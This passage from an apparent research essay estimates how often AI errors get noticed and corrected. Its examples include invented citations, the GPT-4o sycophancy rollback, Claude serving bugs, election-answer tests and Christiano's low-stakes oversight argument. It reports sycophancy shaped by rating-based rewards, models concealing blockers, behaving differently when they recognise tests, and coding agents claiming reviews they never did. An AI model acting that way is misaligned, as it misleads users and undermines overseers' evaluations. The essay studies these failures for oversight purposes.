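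A court could avoid much of this work by asking the software only whether each case exists. Giving the software access to a paid database would also help. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them as false, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 66%. In a blog post on the research, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen documents at or before filing. People could then correct their citations before an opponent or judge spent time on them.

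A false suspicion of AI use also takes up time, even when the citation errors are real. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a New Jersey case, the judge and the defense noticed wrong citations and quotations in a brief. The judge spent months working out where the errors came from, which involved conflicting sworn statements and a hearing, according to Above the Law (2026). It turned out that nobody had used generative AI, and a paralegal had been doing much of the drafting.

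As with scientific references, checking only whether cited cases exist would miss real authorities cited for claims they don't support. Such citations appear in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database (42%).

Newer AI models still have trouble with this kind of error. Demir gave ten models passages from court opinions and asked them to choose from a list what the cited case had decided. In 1,670 questions, the correct answer was "none" because no decision on the list was right. The six models that generate text chose a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of these questions. The other four models give a probability for each answer. The most cautious of them chose a wrong decision in 30% of these questions, but it also wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the questions that had a correct decision on the list. Most of the ten were small, cheap models, and the text-generating ones ran with little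 or no reasoning, so stronger systems would probably do better.

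## Faults in deployed chatbots and what users reported

People usually talk to a chatbot in private, so no referee or opposing lawyer reads its answers. The person who asked is often the only one who could catch a mistake. But the developer can gather ratings and complaints from all its users and correct the model for everyone, which no journal or court can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account, with dates, of a 2025 fault that their users complained about. OpenAI withdrew its faulty model within days, but Anthropic took weeks to find the causes of its fault.

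### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had reached everyone by Friday. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd praise online while OpenAI monitored their feedback and its own data. On Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took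 about 24 hours.

The withdrawal therefore began four days after the first users received the update and was complete after about five. That is more than a hundred times faster than the typical retraction of a scientific paper. But this fault was unusually easy to notice, because it appeared suddenly, it affected conversations on many subjects, and people could recognize it without knowing the right answer to their question. OpenAI doesn't separate what it learned from ratings, public complaints and its own staff, so the thumbs-down button may not have contributed much.

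### How ratings contributed to the fault

User ratings had also helped cause the problem. In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

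Suppose someone shows the model a weak business plan. OpenAI's main signal might give a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the ratings signal gives them 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply wins:

frank: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76
flattering: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56

If ratings count for 70%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66, and training makes the model more likely to flatter. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the weight it gives each signal, but the company describes the same mechanism. It believes the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses.

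OpenAI blames the flattery only partly on ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't describe retraining the model without the ratings signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery came from ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

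### What the tests before release had shown

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI needed another kind of evidence, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

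Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before release that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody specifically flagged. OpenAI gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

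Users in OpenAI's A/B test had the same model that others complained about a few days later. Someone who receives a compliment may simply enjoy it, and the pattern of flattery becomes obvious only when people compare conversations. A smaller increase in flattery might never have drawn enough attention for OpenAI to withdraw the update.

### Three bugs in Claude

The second fault affected Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run Claude's models, rather than to a change in the models themselves.

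The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or introduced errors into code. A language model writes by repeatedly picking from a list of likely next words or word fragments, and the third bug sometimes dropped the most likely one from the list.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
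|---|---|
| 5 August | The first bug begins |
| Early August | Users start to complain |
| 25–26 August | The other two bugs begin |
| 29 August | A routine change makes the first bug much more common |
| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation |
| 4 September | Anthropic fixes the first bug for most users |
| 12 September | Anthropic announces that it has found the root causes |
| 17 September | Anthropic closes the incident and publishes its account |

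The first bug lasted 30 days, more than seven times as long as users had the flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI began to withdraw it. Anthropic closed the whole episode in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), 43 days after it began.

### Why the complaints did not identify the cause

Anthropic said early complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. The first bug initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose the model gave a million answers a day, users rated 1% of them, and 5% of the ratings were negative. A normal day would bring 500 negative ratings. If the bug spoiled 0.8% of the answers and users disliked half of the spoiled ones they rated, that number would rise by about 36, or 7%. A busy Monday or a new group of customers could just as easily cause a rise of that size.

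On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which sent far more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. On the same assumptions, a day at that rate would add 720 negative ratings, more than doubling the total. Anthropic noticed a jump in complaints on 29 August but didn't immediately connect it to the change, which had seemed routine.

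The complaints were also inconsistent, because the three bugs overlapped and each had different symptoms depending on the model and the platform. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-ups, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had no trouble. With the word-choice bug, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

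Some users concluded that Anthropic was giving them a worse model to save money or cope with demand. The company denied this in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, saying that it never makes its models worse because of high demand, the hour or the load on its servers. The users were right that the answers had become worse, but they couldn't see how requests moved between servers, so their complaints were good evidence of the problem but not of its cause.

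### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. None of these revealed the decline that users were reporting. The evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may see the error message and correct it, so the task still counts as a success even though the user had to wait longer and read through a confusing failed attempt.

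Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. If a bug sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong server, it affects about eight questions in a 1,000-question test. A model that normally scores 80% would lose only about 0.6 percentage points, even if it got all eight wrong. With a fresh set of questions each time, its score would typically vary by about 1.3 points by chance. Anthropic could have detected the drop by running many more questions, but only if the test requests passed through the faulty systems. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

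Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it meant that engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers people were describing. They would have had the same difficulty with any fault that people mentioned on social media without sending the conversation to the company.

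Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Users had noticed the decline weeks before the evaluations showed anything. The first two steps of the correction chain worked reasonably well here, and most of the delay came afterwards, while Anthropic decided whether the complaints were meaningful and searched for the causes. It had strong reasons to act, since its customers pay for good answers and can switch to a competitor.

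Many of the affected users were regular customers, which helped them notice the decline. A programmer who uses Claude every day may notice that it fails at a task it managed last week, but someone who asks a single question about a medicine has no earlier answers to compare. Even regular users would have had no decline to report if Claude had been equally poor since its release.

### How often users rate, correct or accept a wrong answer

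OpenAI writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". If so, negative ratings have high precision. OpenAI's account doesn't give their recall, which is the share of wrong answers that get a thumbs-down. It also doesn't give the share of all answers that get any rating, or how often users correct or accept a wrong answer.

A developer can't tell from a count of negative ratings how many errors a model made, just as a reader can't tell from a list of retractions how many papers are wrong, without knowing what share of errors people notice and what share of those they report. If a developer receives 500 negative ratings on a million answers, the model might be wrong 1% of the time, with users noticing half of its errors and rating a tenth of those they notice. The developer would receive the same number of negative ratings if the model were wrong 10% of the time and users noticed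 only one error in 20 and rated a tenth of those.

Conversation logs contain other signs that a user has noticed a mistake. Users may object in their next message, ask the question again in different words or tell the model to start over. To find out how often users do this after a wrong answer, researchers would need to check the answers themselves. They could, for example, fact-check 1,000 logged answers to factual questions. If 100 were wrong, and users objected to 10 of them, asked again after another 15 and moved on after the other 75, users would have visibly challenged a quarter of the errors.

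Even this would not give an exact rate of acceptance. Some of the 75 might have noticed the error and used a search engine instead, and some of the 15 might have asked again because they wanted a shorter answer. The researchers could narrow the uncertainty by interviewing a sample of users soon afterwards.

The doctors who sent faulty AI drafts to simulated patients knew the subject and had a duty to check. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so ordinary users probably accept at least as large a share of factual errors as the doctors did. They may do better with faults that show up as soon as they try the answer, such as a recipe that lacks an ingredient or a program that crashes.

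Developers can turn the errors users report into permanent tests. OpenAI's October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has a section called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Tests built from reported errors can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes. But they can include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so models could score better on them every year while unnoticed errors became more common.

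### Omissions that a user can't see

Users are even less likely to notice a mistake when an AI agent has done the work out of sight. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarize the sales reports in a folder, and the March report is missing. A good agent would mention this. If it summarizes the other reports without doing so, the manager gets a polished document with nothing visibly wrong.

OpenAI tests whether its models mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, failed to do so more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behavior. OpenAI disclosed the omissions at launch in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and the accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers them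 in a section titled "Blocker Deception". The company has added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions.

OpenAI could count these omissions because its testers knew about the obstacles. A user could report one with the thumbs-down button only after discovering the missing file independently. Users might even prefer the incomplete report, since a confident summary looks better than one that begins with a list of problems.

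The rate in tests may also differ from the rate in real use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he regards similar scores as a sign of decline. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, it may fail to mention obstacles more often when working for customers than in tests. OpenAI's results don't show whether this happens with omissions.

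The problem is not limited to one company. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading coding agents to review collections of code or text documents. They then compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent hadn't opened some of the files it was supposed to review. In about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Multiplying the two shares,

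2/3 × 4/5 ≈ 0.53

so in roughly half of all runs, the user would have received a report that hid an incomplete review.

The researchers had planted defects in the files in all five scenarios, which they designed to test coverage of many files. Agents that overclaimed missed these defects almost twice as often as agents that opened every file, so the omissions had practical consequences, at least in these scenarios. Letting an agent split the work among several assistant agents increased the number of files opened but didn't fix the misleading reports.

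A user could have caught the false claims by comparing the record of opened files with the full list of files. This takes less time than repeating the review, and software could do it automatically. But a user who trusts the report has no reason to check, and the record can't show whether the agent understood the files it opened.

### Wrong answers to voters

Outside testers can look for errors without waiting for a user to notice one. They choose questions with known answers, put them to several chatbots and count the mistakes. Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested this way. Katie McQue reported the results for the public broadcaster NPR on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

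In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

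Users are badly placed to report such errors because someone who has to ask when registration closes can't tell a wrong date from a right one. Someone who misses the deadline may find out weeks later, at a polling place, and may not remember where the date came from. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about a deadline and 14% get a wrong answer. If one in 20 of those 14,000 people notices, and they report errors as often as the people in Maier's newspaper stories did, the company will receive about 75 reports, or one for every 187 wrong answers.

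Other outside tests found higher error rates, though they used different questions and defined errors differently. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (September 2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, separated incomplete answers from wrong ones. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

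| Test | Published | Faulty answers | What counted as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, in McQue | November 2026 | 14% | Wrong or outdated voting logistics |
| ISD, all faults | September 2026 | 29% | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated |
| ISD, misleading answers only | September 2026 | 12% | Could mislead voters and affect their ability to vote |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | May 2026 | Nearly 36% | At least one factual error about elections |

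The two strictest measures of voting information are close, at 14% and 12%, but both are averages across models that differ widely. In ISD's test, which used general questions in English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. Two of Muse Spark's answers wrongly gave 4 November as the date of Election Day, an error any user with a calendar of political events could have caught. An omitted deadline or form of identification is much harder for a voter to notice.

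Repeated tests can also show whether a model has improved. In follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rates of two models had dropped to zero, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. But when the testers asked ChatGPT who was running in the current primaries for governor, 88.9% of its lists were incomplete, and a voter who saw only real candidates on a list would have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

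One safeguard is to send voters to an official source, where they can check the answer. The States United Democracy Center (2026), an elections nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from fall 2025 and winter 2026. Fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

Outside tests also have limits. Testers write the questions, so the error rates they measure may not match those in real conversations, where people ask vaguer questions and add details about themselves. The dispute over Claude shows that results can also depend on how testers access the model. Tests cover only the subjects that somebody thought to check, so a test of voting information would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed over a weekend.

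Test results also have to come out early enough for companies to act on them. ISD published its results in September, which left companies weeks to correct the chatbots before the election. NPR's story appeared the day before the vote, when registration had already closed in many states.

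## The cases compared, and an estimate for AI errors

No profession has a full record of its errors, from those it made to those it corrected. Maier's newspaper survey comes closest. The table compares the seven cases. An empty cell means nobody has measured the figure.

| Case | Type of error | Who finds it | Share noticed | Share corrected | Delay | How researchers counted the errors | Main bias |
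|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | Fraud and serious flaws | Volunteers, editors, authors | | | Median 640 days | | The list contains only caught errors |
| Re-checked papers | Duplicated images | Volunteers, other readers | 5–7% in public | 5% | | Audit of all 608 papers on one topic | The field already looked suspicious |
| Newspaper stories | Wrong facts | People in the stories | At least 11% | 2% | | Survey of people in the stories | Some alleged errors are not errors |
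| Planted errors | False statements, flawed methods, bad medical advice | Wikipedia editors, referees, doctors | Wikipedia 49%, referees 29%, doctors about 33% | Wikipedia 28–40% | Wikipedia: median 2 hours 15 minutes | Researchers inserted them | Checkers had a new edit to inspect or a duty to read |
| AI-invented references | Works that don't exist | Readers, editors, falsely cited scholars | | 1.6% so far | 8 and 9 months in two retractions | Software audit of 2.5 million papers | Most of the papers were recent |
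| AI-invented case law | Decisions that don't exist | Opposing lawyers, judges | | | 9 days and 16 weeks in two cases | | The list contains only errors a court discussed |
| Chatbot faults | Flattery, garbled or wrong answers | Users, outside testers | | | 5 and 43 days for two faults | Test questions with known answers | Testers choose the questions |

The delay for retracted papers comes from Joëts and Mignon. The figures for re-checked papers come from *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, and the newspaper figures come from Maier in *Nieman Reports*. Magnus tested Wikipedia, Schroter and colleagues tested referees, and Biro and colleagues tested doctors. Topaz and colleagues audited the invented references.

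Five features might explain why the figures differ so much: how easily someone can check the claim, whether the error harms someone who knows about it, how many informed people read the claim, whether reports of errors are public, and whether the body that must act on an error would lose by doing so. Seven cases with this many empty cells are too little evidence to show how much each feature matters, but they can show where an explanation fails.

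### What makes people notice an error

Easy checks help less than one would expect. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute or two, yet publishers had dealt with only 1.6% of the papers that contained invented ones. Zhao and colleagues consider invented citations among the easiest AI errors to detect, and science arguably the best place to detect them, because its publications are well indexed. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles just by searching for references credited to both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

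The effort a check takes matters much more once somebody has decided to make one. The GPT-5 agent that Liu and colleagues tested on legal briefs reliably detected nonexistent cases but caught only about half of the wrong page numbers.

People harmed by an error have a reason to check, and they often know the right answer. The people in Maier's newspaper stories reported errors in at least 11% of the flawed stories, while outsiders publicly caught 5 to 7% of the papers with faulty images. The higher rate only weakly supports this explanation, since nearly nine in ten of the newspaper sources did not complain. Money may be a better incentive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their fake citations.

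A large, informed audience is no guarantee either. According to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), the company GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in published papers from NeurIPS, a conference whose audience builds and studies AI models. Zhao and colleagues ranked biomedical journals by impact and found markedly fewer invented references in the top tenth and markedly more in the bottom tenth, but no consistent trend in between. But these figures measure what gets into print, not what readers catch afterwards.

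Some evidence suggests that popular papers get more scrutiny after publication. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* reports that 20,784 of the 59,843 papers retracted since PubPeer opened, or about 35%, had drawn comments there before their retraction. Bishop, writing as deevybee, found a share of 58% among the highly cited papers she examined. Part of the gap must come from paper-mill articles, which publishers retract in bulk and few people read.

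### What makes the responsible body act

Publicity has the best evidence of the five. In Brookes's comparison, journals acted on 23% of the public complaints and 3% of the private ones, although publicity probably explains only part of that gap. Attention from journalists can add pressure. PubPeer users flagged two papers by the editor-in-chief of *Biology of Sport*, one of which cited 16 works that don't exist. The editor, who denied using AI, promised corrections after Retraction Watch asked about them.

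The fifth explanation, that institutions are slow when acting hurts them, fits the delays well. A Wikipedia editor loses nothing by deleting someone else's false sentence, and a judge who exposes a fake case is not admitting a mistake. OpenAI risked annoying its customers for as long as it kept the flattering model. But a journal that retracts a paper admits that it should not have published it. Bishop writes that publishers may also fear lawsuits from authors, and that a proper investigation takes a lot of staff time. She estimates, however, that one employee would need only about 40 minutes a day to learn about complaints by reading the new PubPeer comments.

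Lisa Lobry de Bruyn, an agricultural researcher in Australia, read a paper on soil conservation in China that seemed to copy the methods and figures of her own study of forests in Bangladesh. She reported it to the editors at once, within about two months of its publication. Elsevier, the publisher, was still investigating a year after receiving her complaint, so it was responsible for nearly all of the delay.

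### Cases that fit badly

In November 2025 a Springer Nature journal, the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, published an article that criticized PubPeer and cited a nonexistent paper under the name of Ivan Oransky, the co-founder of Retraction Watch. A year later the journal had not updated the article. The invented reference should have been easy to correct, since anyone could look it up, Oransky knew about it, and PubPeer users had publicly flagged five references that did not seem to exist.

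Wikipedia's citations to retracted papers fail in the opposite way, because editors were willing to fix them but weren't looking for them. The citations are easy to check, the discussion pages are public and no editor loses by fixing one, but the median correction still took 3.68 years. Opposing lawyers in court are a third poor fit, because they stand to gain from finding a fake case but, as UIC Law Library recounts, sometimes miss it.

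The first three features seem to affect mainly whether people notice an error, and the other two whether anyone corrects it. A sixth feature, whether someone is already inspecting the text, may matter more than any of these. The highest rates in the table, from 29% to 49%, all come from people who were doing so, such as referees and the volunteers who patrol Wikipedia's recent changes. The rates were much lower where checking was nobody's task.

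### What the estimate covers

Invented references are the only AI errors with counts of both the faulty papers and the corrections, so an estimate for other AI errors has to rely on data about human errors. The ranges below cover AI-written material that people publish or file where others can read it, for two years after publication. An error counts as noticed only if someone reported it, publicly or to the people responsible, because there is no record of those who noticed and kept quiet.

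Where only corrections are on record, the number of reports has to be estimated from the rate at which journals respond. Journals had acted on 21.5% of the suspect papers on PubPeer. The image auditors identified and reported 231 faulty papers, and by July 2025 their reports had led to 74 responses (32%): 46 corrections, 16 retractions, 7 expressions of concern and 5 notices of an investigation. Dividing the share corrected by each of these rates gives a rough range for the share reported.

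### Errors that anyone can look up

This class includes invented references, books and court cases. The calculation starts from the audit in *The Lancet*.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affected papers that publishers had acted on | 45 / 2,810 | 1.6% |
| Remove the 9% of papers that were false alarms | 45 / 2,557 | 1.8% |
| Allow for recent papers (right-censoring) | 1.8% / 0.25 | 7% eventually |
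| Count only action within two years | 7% × 0.54 | 4% |
| Convert corrections into reports | 4% / 0.32 to 4% / 0.215 | 13–19% |

The 0.25 is the share of eventual retractions that publishers, working at their past speed, would have issued by the audit date. The 0.54 is the share of retractions that come within two years, judging from the delays Joëts and Mignon measured. Both figures are based on papers already retracted, so the result could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. That makes the range 2% to 8% for correction and about 6% to 40% for noticing.

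Selection could make the true figure higher or lower. The auditors' software was more likely to flag papers with many fakes. If publishers also deal with those papers first, 4% is too high for the rest. But errors are probably caught more often in contested court filings than in scientific papers, at least when both sides have lawyers. The range excludes those filings because nobody has audited them.

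The adjustment for severity is large. According to Practical Neurology, only 246 of the affected papers contained three or more invented references. If all 45 actions had gone to those papers, publishers would already have dealt with 18% of them. The same two adjustments for time would raise that to about 40% within two years. If publishers paid no attention to severity, the figure would be 4%, the same as for the other papers. The true rate for the worst papers must be between the two.

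### Errors that only an expert can see

Flawed proofs belong here, as do real sources cited for claims they don't support. The image audit is the best starting point because it shows how many errors people had caught before anyone searched for them systematically. Spotting a duplicated image takes training or special software, but it takes less knowledge than judging a proof.

Journals had corrected or retracted 12 of the 243 faulty papers independently of the audit, or 4.9%. Here the adjustment for time lowers the figure, since about half of the papers had been in print for at least five years. If 54% of the corrections came within two years, the two-year rate is

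4.9% × 0.54 ≈ 2.7%

Dividing by the two response rates suggests that readers had reported 8% to 12% of the faulty papers within two years. Authors may have corrected some of the 12 after finding the mistake themselves, in which case readers reported fewer.

A different method gives a similar answer. Referees in the *BMJ* trial found 29% of the major planted errors when they read a paper closely. If between a tenth and a half of published papers get one such reading in their first two years, experts will notice 3% to 15% of the errors. The share of papers that get a close reading is a guess, and not every reader who finds an error reports it. Duplicated images are also easier to see than most errors in this class, so the lower half of the range is more likely. If publishers act on a fifth to a third of the reports, they will correct about 0.5% to 5% of the errors.

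Retraction rates cover the whole literature rather than one suspect field, so they provide a check on selection. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports an average of about 11 retractions per 10,000 papers from 2000 to 2024. Bik and colleagues found copied or altered features within images in 1% of the papers they examined. Even if every retraction had involved such an image, journals would have retracted only about 11% of the papers with one.

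A broader definition of error gives a much lower figure. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) compares a current retraction rate of about 0.2% with estimates that 40% to more than 80% of the remaining literature is unreliable. On those numbers, journals retract at most one unreliable paper in 200. Much unreliable work contains no definite mistake, and both comparisons leave out ordinary corrections. But the estimate of 0.5% to 5% lies between the two results.

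### Errors that need data the reader lacks

Some errors can't be found by reading the paper or report. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula error was in an unpublished spreadsheet, and a coding agent's report doesn't show which files the agent skipped. The image auditors mention that a researcher can photograph two parts of one tissue sample and label them as different experimental groups. Nobody can prove this from the paper unless the photographs overlap.

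Newspapers provide a ceiling for this class, because each story in Maier's survey had a source who knew facts that other readers did not. If reports also prompted the 19 corrections made without a complaint from the source, people reported errors in at least 149 of the 1,220 flawed stories, or about 12%. The newspapers corrected 1.9% of the flawed stories, or up to 3.8% if half of the alleged errors were not real.

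Many AI-written documents have no such person among their readers. If anywhere from none to half of them have one, people will notice 0% to 6% of these errors, and 0% to 2% will lead to a correction. Adjusting for recent errors doesn't seem worthwhile, since few people go back to an old newspaper story.

In science, hidden faults may take longer to emerge than visible ones. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* found a median delay of 948 days for 748 retractions that involved a conflict of interest, which readers often can't see from the paper, compared with 640 days for all retractions. The comparison is weak because the conflict was the only reason for just 32 of the 748 retractions, but it suggests that a two-year window would miss more than half of the eventual corrections of hidden faults.

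### The ranges and how far to trust them

The last column of figures below adjusts for severity. Newspapers corrected stories with serious errors at roughly two to six times the rate for all flawed stories, so the adjusted range for the second and third classes is the original low end times two and the original high end times six. The figures for the first class come from the papers with three or more invented references.

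| Class of error | Noticed and reported within two years | Corrected within two years | Corrected, serious errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can look it up | 6–40% | 2–8% | 4–40% |
| Only an expert can see it | 3–15% | 0.5–5% | 1–30% |
| Needs data the reader lacks | 0–6% | 0–2% | 0–12% |

The ranges for lookup errors are the most reliable because they start from real AI errors. There is perhaps a 70% chance that both the noticing rate and the correction rate lie inside them. Publishers could narrow the noticing range considerably by disclosing how many of the 2,810 papers readers had complained about. That number would replace the response rate taken from PubPeer.

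For errors that need an expert, the chance is more like 60%. Bianchi and colleagues have a list of 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 AI papers. The most useful measurement would be a quick search of public comments, corrections and later versions of those papers to count how many of the mistakes anyone had already pointed out. If the count were 50 or more, the upper end of the noticing range would be too low.

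The third pair of ranges is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because it depends on an assumption about who reads AI output. Researchers could test it by checking coding agents' logs for cases where an agent claimed to have read a file it never opened, then asking the users whether they had noticed. In all three classes, the serious-errors column is less certain than the rest of the table.

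### Whether important errors do much better

An average over all errors may be misleading. Most of the newspaper errors were minor, as Slate pointed out, and a wrong age may not be worth anyone's time to correct. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers contained only one or two invented references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate than a retraction when such references are incidental to the findings. But Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want publishers to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. If Topaz is right, many of the uncaught invented references do little harm.

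The objection is partly correct, so the table has a separate column for serious errors. But an error's consequences don't make it easier to see. Reinhart and Rogoff's mistake stood for three years while politicians cited the paper, and central banks used the *Nature* climate study before anyone publicly questioned its Uzbek data. According to the University of Eastern Finland, some of the invented references already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

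Readers respond to what looks odd, and a serious error may look normal. Nuijten and colleagues found more gross inconsistencies among results reported as significant, which are the ones researchers usually hope for. A correction rate above half for serious errors would be higher than the top of every range in the table. That seems possible for an invented case cited in a major lawsuit, but there is no sign of it in science or newspapers.

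### Whether human publishing is a fair model

Most AI output goes to one person and is never published. A scientific paper may have hundreds of readers, any of whom can report a mistake, so the ranges could greatly overstate the chance that someone catches an error in a chatbot's private answer. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of noticing an error, 100 readers would together have a 63% chance of catching it. Real readers tend to overlook the same things, which reduces the advantage of a larger audience but can't eliminate it.

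In other ways, a single reader is better placed than the public to catch errors. Someone who asked for a summary of their own meeting knows what happened there, and someone who plans to act on an answer has more reason to check it than someone skimming a journal. But even doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors planted in AI drafts, so a third is a plausible upper figure for the share of errors users catch in private answers on subjects they know well. On unfamiliar subjects, users are in much the same position as readers without the data, so the lowest range in the table is the better guide.

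The ranges for correction don't apply to errors that users fix privately. A user who spots a wrong answer can fix their own copy, which prevents the harm but leaves no public record and doesn't alert the developer.

The other difference, which helps the developer, is that a faulty model can make the same mistake in thousands of conversations, while a newspaper error usually occurs once. If a fault causes 5,000 bad answers and one affected user in 1,000 reports it, the developer can expect about five reports.

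## What the rates and delays mean for oversight that learns from deployment

Five reports may be enough for a developer to find a fault and correct it in every later conversation. In several approaches to overseeing AI, developers expect a model to make mistakes after release and rely on feedback to remove the faults before they do much harm. Whether this works depends on how many mistakes produce any feedback, and how soon.

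### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out the idea most precisely, in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the model's average behavior over a long period. The developer keeps training the model on the decisions it faces. When conditions change, the model may do badly for a while, but more training corrects it before the losses add up. The approach also requires that the model can't seize resources or corrupt its own training in the meantime.

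Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the delay before the developer can train on a decision, counted in further decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

Suppose the worst mistake costs $10, the delay is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. After a million decisions, the loss is at most $1 million, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is at most $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this kind for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

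The argument assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the developer can score every decision correctly. Silent errors violate that assumption. If 1% of decisions contain a $10 mistake that the developer scores as a success, these mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per decision, however long training continues. After 10 billion decisions, the loss under the formula would be at most one cent per decision, but the unseen mistakes would still cost ten cents.

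Christiano acknowledges that real feedback is imperfect and that some of it takes years to arrive. Silent errors mean that low stakes alone aren't enough, but they don't refute his argument, because he chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. He also warns that things could go wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

### A design that checks every answer

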